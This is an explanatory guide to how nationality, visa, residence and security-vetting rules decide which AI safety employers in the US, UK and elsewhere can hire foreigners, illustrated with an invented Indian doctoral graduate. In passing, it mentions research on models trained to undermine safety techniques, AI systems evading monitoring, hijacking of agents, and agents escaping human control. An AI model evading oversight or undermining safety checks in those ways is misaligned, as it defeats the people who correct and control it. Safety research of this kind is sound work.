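# Citizenship, visa and location constraints in choosing between AI safety employers

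## What has to be true before a foreigner can take an AI safety job?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. It includes technical research, testing and government policy. Many of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, but the people who want them live all over the world. Some are non-citizens, who do not hold citizenship of the country where the job is, even if they have lived there for years. Others are non-residents, who live in another country, whatever their citizenship. Both groups need more than skill to be hired, because nationality rules, immigration law and distance also matter, far more for some employers than for others.

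### The four kinds of employer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety researchers work mainly on their employer's own models. Anthropic's job notice for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, live in March 2026, includes a sample project of training language models to undermine the company's safety techniques and measuring how well the models succeed.

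Nonprofits include think tanks, which study policy questions and publish advice for governments, and technical research groups such as METR in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Careers* page, its staff develop ways to measure what AI systems can do without human help and study how well those systems can evade monitoring.

Universities employ professors, research scientists and fellows to work on problems that take longer and are often more theoretical. UC Berkeley's job advertisement *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) describes a role at its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) that involves inventing and testing decision-making algorithms, developing formal frameworks for safe AI systems and mentoring doctoral students.

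Governments run their own testing centres and employ the officials who write and enforce AI policy. The US centre is CAISSI (called CAISI until September 2026), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Its staff attack AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to see whether an outsider could hijack them. The staff also evaluate what models can do in chemistry, biology and hacking.

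The work at these employers overlaps a good deal. METR (2026) has evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and leading companies go to CAISSI for the same service. Pay varies much more. Anthropic's notice offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year, METR offered an infrastructure engineer roughly $286,000 to $429,000, and UC Berkeley offered $124,200 to $156,000. These are different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but a rule that bars a candidate from one employer and not another can cost them a lot of money.

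### Three separate conditions

A foreigner can take one of these jobs only if all of the following are true:

1. The employer may hire someone of that nationality.
2. The candidate may legally work in the country where the job is.
3. The candidate can be where the employer does the work.

The employer also has to have a vacancy. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring anyone, American or foreign.

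Condition 1 matters mostly for government jobs. With some exceptions, only US citizens and nationals (a small group, chiefly from American Samoa) can work for the US federal government, according to OPM, its personnel office. CAISI requires citizenship. Other governments have different rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles, according to its *Careers* page. Among private employers, Anthropic and METR both offer to sponsor visas, so they can hire non-Americans.

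Some government posts also require a security clearance, which is official approval to see classified material. For example, one federal vacancy on USAJOBS, the US government's jobs site, involves testing frontier AI systems against realistic cyber targets and requires immediate access to classified intelligence. Applicants for a post like that need a clearance as well as US citizenship.

Citizens and permanent residents of a country automatically meet condition 2 there. Everyone else needs the government's permission, which an employer cannot guarantee. Anthropic promises to make every reasonable effort to get a visa for anyone it makes an offer to, and keeps an immigration lawyer to help, but warns that it cannot succeed for every role and every candidate.

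Condition 3 is the most flexible of the three, because employers set it themselves and sometimes make exceptions. CAISI staff work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. Anthropic expected its staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office and preferred Bay Area candidates for the alignment post. METR has a fairly strong preference for technical staff who can come to Berkeley, though it does not entirely rule out remote work. For operations roles, it expects to consider only people who can move. Remote work also changes which country's law matters. An engineer who works from Nairobi for a nonprofit in Berkeley needs the right to work in Kenya, which a US visa would not provide.

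A foreigner can meet one condition and still fail another. A green card holder (a permanent resident of the US) living in San Francisco can start work immediately at almost any private employer in the city, but most federal jobs are closed to them. Some agencies do hire permanent residents, as GoGovernment's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students* notes, but security clearances generally go only to citizens. For work outside federal agencies, *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points green card holders to some jobs on congressional staffs, and non-citizens in general to think tanks.

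CAISSI is allowed to hire a US citizen who lives in Nairobi, and that person may work anywhere in the US, but the nearest CAISSI office is some 12,000 kilometres away. No official has to approve the move, but the cost of moving, a partner's career or a parent who needs care can keep someone out of a job as surely as a visa refusal can.

A Kenyan engineer in the same city with an offer from a lab in San Francisco has the reverse problem. The lab is free to hire them and they are happy to move, but they cannot start without a visa.

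### Permission to work, and who holds it

These are the terms that come up most often:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Visa | A visa is a government's permission for a foreigner to enter the country for a stated purpose, such as study or work. |
| Visa sponsorship | An employer sponsors a visa when it formally supports a foreign worker's permission to work, which usually ties the worker to that employer. |
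| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | OPT lets a foreign student at a US university work for a limited time in their field of study. |
| H-1B | The H-1B is the main US work visa for graduate-level jobs, and for most employers the government caps the number each year and selects among the applications. |
| Cap-exempt employer | A cap-exempt employer is a university, or a nonprofit or government research body, that can file H-1B petitions outside the annual limit. |
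| O-1A | The O-1A is a US work visa, with no annual limit, for people with a record of extraordinary ability in fields such as science. |
| Green card | A green card gives a foreigner permanent residence in the US, with the right to work for almost any private employer and a path to citizenship. |
| Citizenship | Citizenship is full legal membership of a country, and it includes the right to live and work there without a visa. |
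| Security clearance | A security clearance is official approval to see classified material, which a government grants after investigating a person's background. |
| SC and DV | Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV) are two levels of UK clearance, of which DV is the higher. |

Some of these permissions belong to the worker, and others depend on the employer. The employer files the H-1B petition, which covers one employer and one position, according to UC San Diego's guidance for its departments. An H-1B worker who wants to move to another lab therefore needs that lab to file a petition too, while a green card holder can simply change jobs. OPT falls in between, since the student can choose the employer, but the work has to relate directly to the degree and the permission expires. A researcher who wants to leave a lab over a safety decision can do so much more easily with a green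 card than with an H-1B.

Some rules depend on citizenship, some on residence and some on country of birth. CAISSI requires citizenship, so someone who has lived in California for thirty years without becoming a US citizen is not eligible. UK vetting also depends on residence. According to AISI, SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV usually requires ten or more. A British citizen who returns after a decade abroad can fail to meet these requirements, while a foreigner who has spent the past three years in Manchester may meet the one for SC. Country of birth affects the wait for a US green card, because the law limits how many can go to people from any one country in a year. In most cases, an engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue, which is one of the longest.

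### One candidate at four employers

Nandini, an invented candidate, was born in Pune and holds only an Indian passport. She is in the United States on a student visa and is about to finish a doctorate in computer science at a university in Michigan. Suppose that one employer of each kind offers her a job on the terms it published in 2026.

Nandini has the advantage of being able to use OPT. According to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), existing rules allow graduates 12 months of OPT, and those in science or technology can add another 24. She could therefore work for up to three years before needing a different permission. But OPT may become very expensive. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), proposes charging $70,000 for a student's first OPT and $30,000 for any later one. The department published the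 proposal in October 2026 with thirty days for public comment, and the fees will not take effect unless it issues a final rule.

Her nationality is no obstacle at Anthropic. She can start on OPT but will need a longer-term visa to stay after it ends, probably an H-1B. Because Anthropic is a company, its petition would fall under the annual limit, and she might not be selected. If her research record is strong enough, she could avoid the limit with an O-1A. She also has to move to the Bay Area, but a domestic move needs no approval.

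Condition 2 is quite different at METR, a few miles away across the bay. METR is a nonprofit and says it can probably sponsor technical staff for a cap-exempt H-1B, which has no lottery. Nandini might earn less there than at Anthropic, but she would have a better chance of still being in the country in four years. That is a serious consideration for her that a citizen choosing between the same two offers wouldn't have.

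The UC Berkeley post shows that where a candidate is living when the offer comes can matter a great deal. The university's notice, which closed in February 2026, ruled out sponsoring any new H-1B petition from abroad that would incur the $100,000 fee President Trump introduced in September 2025. Nandini is already in the US. Stanislaus State, another Californian public university, tells academics in her situation that it can consider changing them from student status to an H-1B, because it currently understands that the fee does not apply to them. The Berkeley post was for one year, with a possible extension, and her OPT would cover the first year without an H-1B. A classmate with the same degree and passport who had already gone home to Pune could have used neither the change of status nor OPT.

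A federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The administration renewed it in September, although the courts were still blocking it (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). Terms can also differ within a single research centre. *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)*, a job-board listing from May 2026, describes a fellowship at the same Berkeley centre as eligible for visa sponsorship, with two years of funding, renewable for a third.

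CAISSI would have to turn Nandini down under condition 1 because she is not a US citizen, even though she lives in the US, will soon have permission to work there, and would happily move to Washington or San Francisco. A green card would not be enough either. She would have to get one and then naturalise, which can take decades for someone born in India.

By contrast, the British government's AISI could hire her for a technical role and sponsor her visa. Because India belongs to the Commonwealth, she would also meet the nationality rule for its non-technical roles. She would have to move to London or one of the six other British cities where AISI staff can use a government office. Since she has never lived in the UK, she would probably have to choose a role that needs no vetting.

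## Which government AI safety jobs can non-citizens hold?

The US and UK governments each run an institute that tests frontier AI models. As of 30 September 2026, the American institute, CAISI, required US citizenship for every staff job. The British institute, AISI, opens its technical roles to almost all nationalities and applies the civil service's nationality requirements only to its other roles, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

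The difference comes from general laws about government employment, most of them decades older than either institute, rather than from the work itself. Both institutes test unreleased models and work with national security specialists.

### The American rules on appointment and pay

Most non-citizens can't hold US federal jobs because one rule limits whom an agency may appoint and another limits whom it may pay.

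The first dates from 1976. Until then, the ban on foreigners was only a regulation of the Civil Service Commission, the government's personnel office at the time. In June, the Supreme Court struck it down in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*. The Court held that the Commission's general ban violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, but that Congress or the president could impose such a ban (Ford, 1976, *Letter to the Speaker of the House*). President Ford did so three months later.

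*Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976) restricted the competitive service, the large part of the federal workforce that agencies fill through open competition, to US citizens and nationals. It let the government's personnel office authorise hiring a foreigner in a specific case, when the efficiency of the service makes it necessary, or for a temporary post. The same wording was still in force in January 2026 as *§ 7.3* of the Code of Federal Regulations, except that the Office of Personnel Management now holds the power to make exceptions. Agencies can use the exception only when they can't find a qualified citizen, according to *Employment of Noncitizens*, an old page from the federal jobs site.

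The second rule is a condition that Congress attaches to government spending. The version in the fiscal 2026 bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in January, forbids the use of any appropriation to pay a federal employee stationed in the continental United States unless that person is one of the following:

- a US citizen
- a green card holder who is seeking citizenship
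- a refugee, or a person with asylum, who has formally declared an intention to become a permanent resident and then a citizen
- a person who owes allegiance to the United States, which covers nationals from American Samoa

Green card holders and refugees have to sign an affidavit about their status before they start. A false affidavit is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $4,000 or up to a year in prison, and the government can sue to recover the salary. The few exemptions cover groups such as temporary translators and some foreign firefighters, but not AI researchers. The condition applies to one fiscal year at a time, and fiscal 2026 ended in September. Temporary funding laws usually carry the old conditions forward, but candidates should ask the agency for the current text.

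According to *Employment of Non-Citizens*, an archived federal guide, an agency that wants to hire a foreigner into the competitive service has to satisfy Ford's order, the spending law and immigration law. Some agencies also have their own citizenship requirements. Ford's order does not apply to the excepted service, which includes the many federal jobs that agencies fill outside the usual competitive procedure, such as those for government lawyers. Harvard Law School, which advises its students on public-interest jobs, says agencies can consider non-citizens for these legal posts but still have to obey the spending law. That effectively stops them from sponsoring work visas.

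The two rules affect people differently depending on their immigration status:

| Status | Competitive service | Excepted service | Staff job in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or national | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green card holder seeking citizenship | Only if OPM makes an exception | Yes, if the agency is willing | Yes, if the office is willing |
| Refugee or person with asylum who has made the declaration | Only if OPM makes an exception | Yes, if the agency is willing | Yes, if the office is willing |
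| Green card holder not seeking citizenship | No | No | No |
| Person on a student or work visa | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the table means only that the law permits the hire. Harvard Law School warns that agencies strongly prefer citizens, and that some agencies have stopped considering green card holders because they have enough qualified American applicants.

CAISI's citizenship requirement is stricter than it has to be. A green card holder who is seeking citizenship could receive a federal salary, and OPM could in principle approve the appointment. NIST's own job adverts provide some evidence of need. It advertised a post on the team that assesses frontier models, and another for a social scientist to manage partnerships with frontier labs, under "direct-hire authority", which is for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". Direct hire lets managers skip the usual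 ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. NIST has therefore used the shortage to hire Americans faster, but not to hire non-citizens.

A more relaxed CAISI policy would not help Nandini, the Indian doctoral student from the previous section. OPM could approve her appointment, but the spending law would prevent NIST from paying her while she was on OPT or an H-1B.

### Why AISI can treat researchers differently

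British law also keeps "aliens" out of the civil service, under an act of 1919, but the term does not cover Commonwealth or Irish citizens. An Indian, a Nigerian or a Canadian can therefore apply for a policy job at AISI straight away, while an American usually can't. AISI also accepts other foreigners who have indefinite leave to remain (the British equivalent of a green card) or EU settled status (created for Europeans who lived in the UK before Brexit), or who meet certain other criteria. Departments reserve some posts for British nationals, mostly in areas such as intelligence, defence and diplomacy.

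Under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, a minister can certify a foreigner's employment despite the ban if no suitable British candidate is available, or if the foreigner has exceptional qualifications or experience. AISI does not name the legal power it relies on, but this one would explain the split between its roles. It is much easier to argue that Britain is short of people who can design a test for deception in a frontier model than that it is short of people who can run a finance team.

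AISI already treats its researchers as scarce when it sets their pay. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers who want to work on controlling future AI agents, the most senior technical staff earn £145,000. Just over half of that is a normal civil service salary, and the rest is a technical allowance. In the same notice, AISI encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the standard nationality requirements, but says only that it "may be able to" offer them a role. These candidates should therefore get confirmation before turning down another offer.

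AISI also takes some people on secondment or on consulting contracts. A secondee usually stays employed by the university or company that lends them, so secondment may be another way for AISI to bring in foreign specialists without making them civil servants.

Besides meeting the nationality rules, all successful applicants for the agent-control roles need a criminal record check and basic personnel screening. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires recent residence in the UK.

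### Working with CAISSI without being an employee

The two American rules cover appointment and pay, so they don't apply to researchers whom the government neither appoints nor pays. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as alternatives to a federal job, and stated no nationality requirement for either.

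**Guest researchers.** NIST has one guest programme for US citizens and another for everyone else. Citizens propose an idea to the relevant NIST division, which asks its laboratory director to approve the project (NIST, 2009). One route in the foreign programme is to work directly with a NIST scientist, funded by a fellowship, grant or other outside source. Some guests come on a J-1, a visa for exchange visitors, which needs approval from NIST and the State Department. NIST may contribute to their living expenses.

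To join CAISI as a guest, a foreigner would therefore need a host on one of its teams, a funder and NIST's approval. This is possible in principle, but CAISI does not say whether it hosts any foreigners, and its careers page doesn't explain how to apply as a guest.

This route is common elsewhere at NIST. An official estimated that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people there were international guest researchers, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026). At least half of these guest researchers were probably graduate students or postdocs.

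Working at NIST has also become much less secure for non-citizens. Early in 2026, managers told its scientists that non-citizens could stay for no more than three years, including time already spent there. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), NIST planned to review people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela first, and to finish with Australians, Canadians, New Zealanders and Britons by the end of the year. Scientists there understood that the limit applied even to green card holders. None of them had seen the policy in writing, but NIST's databases already showed earlier end dates, in some cases 31 March.

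NIST backed away on 6 March, when its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote to staff that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no mandatory time limit. But he added that NIST was still reviewing its security procedures, and Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that managers had not restored the original end dates of agreements they had already shortened. Some foreign researchers decided to leave anyway. The people most affected worked in fields such as quantum physics, and the reporting does not mention CAISI. Still, anyone who moves to the US as a NIST guest risks having their agreement shortened at a few weeks' notice.

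**Research associateships.** These are closed to non-citizens. CAISSI's Applied Systems team takes part in a postdoctoral programme that NIST runs with the National Academies, which accepts applications in February and August. Applicants must be US citizens who have held a doctorate for less than five years, according to NIST's *Postdoctoral Students (NRC Postdocs)*. The National Research Council's *NRC Programs at National Institute of Standards and Technology* gives the same citizenship rule. The posts last up to two years and are in the excepted service, so Ford's order does not require this rule. The spending law would exclude visa holders anyway, but green card holders seeking citizenship are excluded only by the programme's own rule.

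A researcher who works with CAISI through a nonprofit stays on the nonprofit's payroll, so neither federal rule affects their salary. A Brazilian at METR could probably help CAISI develop a benchmark or comment on a draft guideline. They would be far less likely to see the results of a classified test, and CAISI could limit their access to its offices and data. For most foreigners in the US, this is the more realistic option because it depends on getting a job at the nonprofit rather than on a special agreement with NIST.

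According to Harvard Law School, federal agencies can also accept unpaid volunteers who have permission to work, including people on OPT. Few graduates can afford to work unpaid, and CAISI does not advertise volunteer positions.

### Congress and state governments

Ford's order covers the competitive service, which does not include congressional staff. For those jobs, a green card holder seeking citizenship has to satisfy only the spending law, so a congressional office can hire someone CAISI would turn down.

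The work can be quite close to AI safety. Staff brief members, draft bills and prepare hearings, either for a single member or for a committee. Committee staff usually do more of the drafting. 80,000 Hours suggests several committees, including the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST. A green card holder on that committee's staff could therefore help write the law that governs CAISI without being eligible to work at CAISI.

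80,000 Hours warns that jobs in Congress are harder to get without citizenship. Each office sets its own policy, and some prefer citizens. Committees that handle intelligence or defence often need staff with a security clearance, which green card holders generally can't get. People on temporary visas have fewer options, though an office can sometimes take them as fellows if an outside organisation pays their salary.

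State governments are more open than either. Most state and local jobs don't require citizenship, according to Harvard Law School, though particular posts may. Candidates still need work authorization, and states rarely budget for visa sponsorship, so these jobs suit green card holders much better than new graduates on OPT. 80,000 Hours considers California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington the most promising states for AI policy. It says states act faster than the federal government and their jobs attract fewer applicants, although Congress could override state laws.

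### The EU, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore

Elsewhere, the rule depends mostly on whether the institute's staff are public officials. A particular vacancy can be stricter than the general law.

**European Union.** The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under EU staff law, temporary and contract staff must be citizens of one of the 27 member states unless the employing authority grants an exception. This applies regardless of where they live, so an Indian engineer who has lived in Berlin for ten years would still need an exception or German citizenship, while a Portuguese citizen living in Boston is eligible. British citizens lost their eligibility with Brexit unless they also hold an EU passport.

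**Canada.** The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of a federal department, so the Public Service Employment Act applies to its civil servants. In competitions open to the public, the act gives preference to veterans first, then to citizens and permanent residents equally. Other foreigners may apply, but they rank behind every qualified candidate in those groups. Permanent residents have far better access to these jobs than green card holders have to US federal jobs. The institute also funds research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and a foreigner on one of those projects would normally work for a university.

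**Australia.** Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, also inside a government department. Public servants there must normally be citizens, as in the United States, but the head of an Australian agency can waive this rule when they consider it appropriate.

**Japan.** The Japanese government holds that officials who exercise public authority must be Japanese nationals. However, Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, whose staff are not national civil servants. This rule does not automatically apply to them, so non-citizens have to check each vacancy.

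In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. Researchers there work for the university, which can hire foreigners who get a work pass.

Japan and Singapore avoided much of the problem by placing their institutes outside the civil service. The US could not easily do the same with CAISI as it stands, because the appointment and pay rules both apply to it as a federal agency.

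### The argument over citizens-only hiring

Ford's stated reasons for his order were that keeping a long-standing policy was in the national interest, and that hiring foreigners without deciding case by case whether it served that interest would make the civil service less efficient. He explained little beyond that. The usual defence is that government employees should be loyal to the country they serve, and that citizenship is the clearest legal sign of loyalty. In its notices for CAISSI jobs, NIST similarly asks for candidates committed to upholding the Constitution.

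Secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict jobs to citizens at an AI testing institute than at most agencies. CAISI's findings on hacking and biology could help an attacker, and the centre works closely with the intelligence agencies. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has warned that NIST's collaborations with outside researchers may create security risks, although the warning covered American researchers as well as foreign ones.

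The third argument is about accountability. Officials use public power on behalf of citizens, and voters may reasonably want them to share the consequences. An evaluator on a work visa also depends on the government for permission to stay in the country, which could make it harder to publish a finding that the White House dislikes. That worry is plausible at CAISSI. In November 2026, two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre had already stopped publishing its research.

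Britain manages without a citizenship rule. AISI employs foreign researchers, gives its staff access to unreleased models, and asks for vetting where a particular job needs it. Vetting examines the individual instead of relying on a passport as a guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold American secrets to Moscow for years, were both born in the United States. The US government is also inconsistent about requiring citizenship, since it lets foreign guests into NIST's laboratories and green card holders into congressional offices.

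Defenders of the American rule can answer that vetting works only when there is a past to check, which is why Britain's higher clearances require years of residence. Britain also takes citizenship into account, with a nationality rule for AISI's non-technical staff. A blanket ban is also simple to run. In the 1976 case, the government argued that one rule for everyone spared it from sorting sensitive posts from ordinary ones, but the Court did not think this enough to justify the Commission's ban.

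Comparing the performance of CAISI and its British counterpart can't show how much CAISI's nationality rule holds it back, because any of its other problems could have a larger effect. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. It has also lost staff, and in April 2026 it hired and fired a director within days.

Secrecy justifies a citizenship rule for jobs that involve classified material, which are mostly closed to foreigners in Britain as well. It is a much weaker reason to exclude non-citizens from jobs such as building software to test models or checking whether a benchmark measures what it should. CAISI could open jobs like those to green card holders who are seeking citizenship if OPM agreed, but it could hire people on visas only if Congress changed the spending law.

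### Who may apply, by country

| Country or body | Kind of role | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | All staff jobs | US citizens |
| United States: CAISSI | Postdoctoral research associateships | US citizens with a recent doctorate |
| United States: NIST | Foreign guest researchers | Non-citizens with a NIST host, funding and approval; CAISSI does not say whether it takes any |
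| United States: other federal agencies | Competitive service | US citizens and nationals, with rare exceptions |
| United States: other federal agencies | Excepted service | Citizens, nationals, green card holders seeking citizenship, and some refugees and people with asylum, unless the agency is stricter |
| United States: Congress | Paid staff | The same groups as for the excepted service, but each office can insist on citizenship |
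| United States: state governments | Most jobs | Anyone with permission to work, though some posts require citizenship |
| United Kingdom: AISI | Technical | Almost all nationalities, with visa sponsorship |
| United Kingdom: AISI | Non-technical | British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status, and some others |
| European Union: AI Office | Temporary and contract staff | Citizens of EU member states, with possible exceptions |
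| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Civil servants | Anyone who may work in Canada, but veterans, citizens and permanent residents have preference |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Public servants | Australian citizens, unless the head of the agency makes an exception |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Agency staff | Depends on the vacancy, because the staff are not national civil servants |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | University researchers | Singaporeans, and foreigners who get a work pass |

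## When do security checks rule people out?

Most AI safety jobs don't need a security clearance. When one does, the check can exclude people who meet every nationality and visa rule. In Britain, the usual obstacle is not having lived in the country long enough in recent years. In the United States, it is not being a US citizen or, for naturalized citizens, sometimes having relatives abroad.

### How a British clearance works

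Candidates can't apply for a clearance themselves. According to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the government's guide for applicants, they need a sponsor, usually the employer, to confirm that the role requires one and open the application. The sponsor also owns the clearance, so a researcher can't get one in advance. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) says employers shouldn't expect applicants to hold a clearance already unless the post is short-term and urgent.

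The candidate fills in a questionnaire, which officials compare with police and MI5 records and, at the higher levels, with credit records. The checks can extend to a partner, parents and anyone the candidate lives with. For the most sensitive jobs, an officer also interviews the candidate, usually for about three hours, on family, money, past drug use, political views and foreign travel. The officer is looking for anything someone could use to bribe or blackmail the candidate. Most of what people are embarrassed about doesn't matter, but lying about it can be enough for a refusal.

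The government's guide to the levels, *National security vetting*, was last updated in September 2024. From lightest to strictest, those relevant to AI work are:

| Level | Who needs it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Every civil servant and government contractor | Identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | People who work near public figures, sites or material that terrorists might target | BPSS, plus a questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records |
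| Security Check (SC) | People with regular access to Secret material | The CTC checks, plus credit history |
| Enhanced Security Check (eSC) | Certain roles that need more assurance than SC | The SC checks, plus a review of finances and an interview |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | People with regular access to Top Secret material | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees |
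| Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV) | A very small number of posts | Similar to DV, with added questions about family and travel and an interview with a supervisor |

BPSS is not formally a clearance, and an employer can carry it out without the vetting agency.

An outside applicant who fails a security check has little recourse. Existing staff and contractors can appeal, first to the organisation that refused them and then to an independent panel. An applicant without a job offer can't appeal, and the government doesn't have to give them a reason. The government advises everyone to stay in their current job until their clearance comes through.

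### How many years in Britain are enough?

Most of the records that officials check are British. Someone who moved to Britain six months ago will probably have no British convictions, bad debts or MI5 file, but an officer can learn almost nothing about them from that. Officials can consult foreign criminal and security records for SC clearance if they think it necessary. That depends on the other government's cooperation, and Britain would not want some governments to know whom it is about to trust with secrets.

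The Cabinet Office's 2018 policy therefore expects between three and ten years of UK residence, depending on the level. A shorter stay is "not necessarily a bar", but officials have to consider whether they can still find out enough. Neither that policy nor the 2024 guide assigns a number of years to each level, and the figures that ministers and employers give don't agree:

| Who gave the figure | CTC | SC | DV |
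|---|---|---|---|
| Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Civil Servants*, a minister's answer to Parliament | 3 years | | |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *National Security Vetting Manager* (2025) | | 5 years | 10 years |
| AISI, careers page | 2 or more | 2 or more | 10 or more |
| AISI, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, March 2026 | | 2 years | About 5 years |
| AISI, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, July 2026 | | 5 years | |
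| Babcock's *Nationality & Security*, from a defence company | | 5 or more | 10 or more |

For DV, ten years is the figure to plan around. It is the top of the Cabinet Office's range, and AISI's department uses it in a notice for the person who would handle AISI's vetting cases. The five-year figure in one AISI notice may be a mistake, or AISI may be willing to argue for an unusually good candidate.

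It is harder to tell whether SC clearance rules someone out, because AISI has published residence requirements of both two years and five years. A candidate who has lived in the UK for three years should ask which applies to a particular vacancy before ruling it out, but shouldn't count on the lower figure.

Suppose that Nandini, the invented Indian computer scientist, accepts a technical role at AISI and arrives in London in January 2027. Each level becomes reachable as follows:

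- **January 2027:** BPSS. She may have to supply police certificates from India and the United States. Employers can also decide to accept some risk when a person has lived in Britain only briefly, according to the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024).
- **January 2029:** CTC and SC, on the figures from AISI's careers page.
- **January 2030:** CTC, on the minister's figure.
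- **January 2032:** SC, on the department's figure.
- **January 2037:** DV.

These are the dates when AISI could open an application. DV can then take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The years also have to be continuous. If Nandini spent eight months of 2034 in Pune looking after a parent, her DV application in 2037 would no longer be routine. The department decides such cases individually and warns that it can't always proceed with them.

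### Britons who come home

The residence test applies to British citizens too. A Londoner who spends four years at a lab in San Francisco and returns in January 2027 starts counting again from that month, as Nandini does. Older British records may help in an individual decision, but they don't make up for the years abroad. When Oppong-Asare was asked in July 2025 about British nationals who had lived abroad, she offered no exemption for them.

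People who already have a clearance can lose the use of it in the same way. According to the government's *Aftercare and existing clearances*, a new employer can take over a clearance only if the gap between jobs is twelve months or less and the person has not lived overseas for more than six months of it. An AISI researcher with DV who resigns to spend a year at Anthropic's headquarters would therefore need a new clearance on returning. A year at a lab's London office would put the clearance at much less risk, so anyone who hopes to move between government and industry has a good reason to prefer a London post to the same job in California.

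Applicants who pass the residence test can still be refused clearance. Officials also weigh nationality and overseas connections, especially to countries that have difficult relations with Britain, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. Two foreign applicants who arrived in Britain on the same day can therefore get different decisions.

The periods may also change. In April 2026 the prime minister commissioned a short review of the vetting system after the Peter Mandelson case, and *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) names Sir Adrian Fulford as its chair. Candidates should check for new guidance before relying on the figures here.

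### Which AISI jobs need which check

The checks vary a lot between AISI's teams. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests how well unreleased models can hack. The team's standing invitation to apply has the same terms as AISI's agent-control roles (BPSS, and preferably CTC), and AISI promises there to state any higher requirement in the job advert.

Appointment to the security engineer post from July 2026 depends on passing SC, although the work, building safe defaults into AISI's cloud systems, is less obviously sensitive. The requirement makes some sense because SC covers people who could cause the same damage as someone with access to Secret material, and an engineer who manages passwords and encryption keys for a whole institute probably could.

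Research that informs policy tends to need more vetting. AISI's *Research Scientist* notice, for a team that briefs ministers and officials on where AI is heading, requires SC and willingness to undergo DV. The team that models how AI agents could escape human control prefers people who can get SC and may ask them for DV, because it draws on expertise from the national security agencies.

A newcomer like Nandini could therefore do a lot at AISI in her first two years, particularly building and running evaluations, but she would have to wait much longer to do classified work on the same subject. A department can appoint someone conditionally during vetting, but that doesn't help a candidate who hasn't been in Britain long enough for vetting to start.

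### The American rule and its exception

In the United States, Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995) restricts security clearances to US citizens and requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

The order contains one narrow exception, which officials call a limited access authorization. An agency can use it only if all of these are true:

- The agency has a compelling reason connected to its mission.
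- The foreigner has special expertise.
- The access is for a specific programme, project or contract.
- The US government would be willing to release information at that level to the person's country of citizenship.
- Investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life.

Only an agency head or a senior official can waive these conditions. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles most clearances. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), which covers military security, reserves the authorization for "rare circumstances" in which the department urgently needs an unusual skill.

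The condition about releasing information means the exception helps some nationalities far more than others. The US shares a lot of intelligence with Canada and Britain, so a Canadian expert in model security might be able to use the exception, but a Chinese expert with the same skills almost certainly couldn't. The exception mainly matters to contractors' staff, since federal agencies can rarely appoint foreigners.

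Naturalised Americans are eligible for a full clearance as soon as they become citizens, but officials still look at their foreign ties. Under the adjudicative guidelines that took effect in 2017, a second nationality does not disqualify anyone by itself, but hiding it or acting in ways that suggest a preference for the other country can.

Foreign relatives matter if they make it more likely that someone could put pressure on the applicant. Officials consider how close the relationship is, which country the relative lives in and what they do there. An American whose parents are retired teachers in Toronto will usually raise fewer concerns than one whose father works for a state-owned company in Shanghai. Strong ties to the United States, such as a family and a long career there, count in the applicant's favour.

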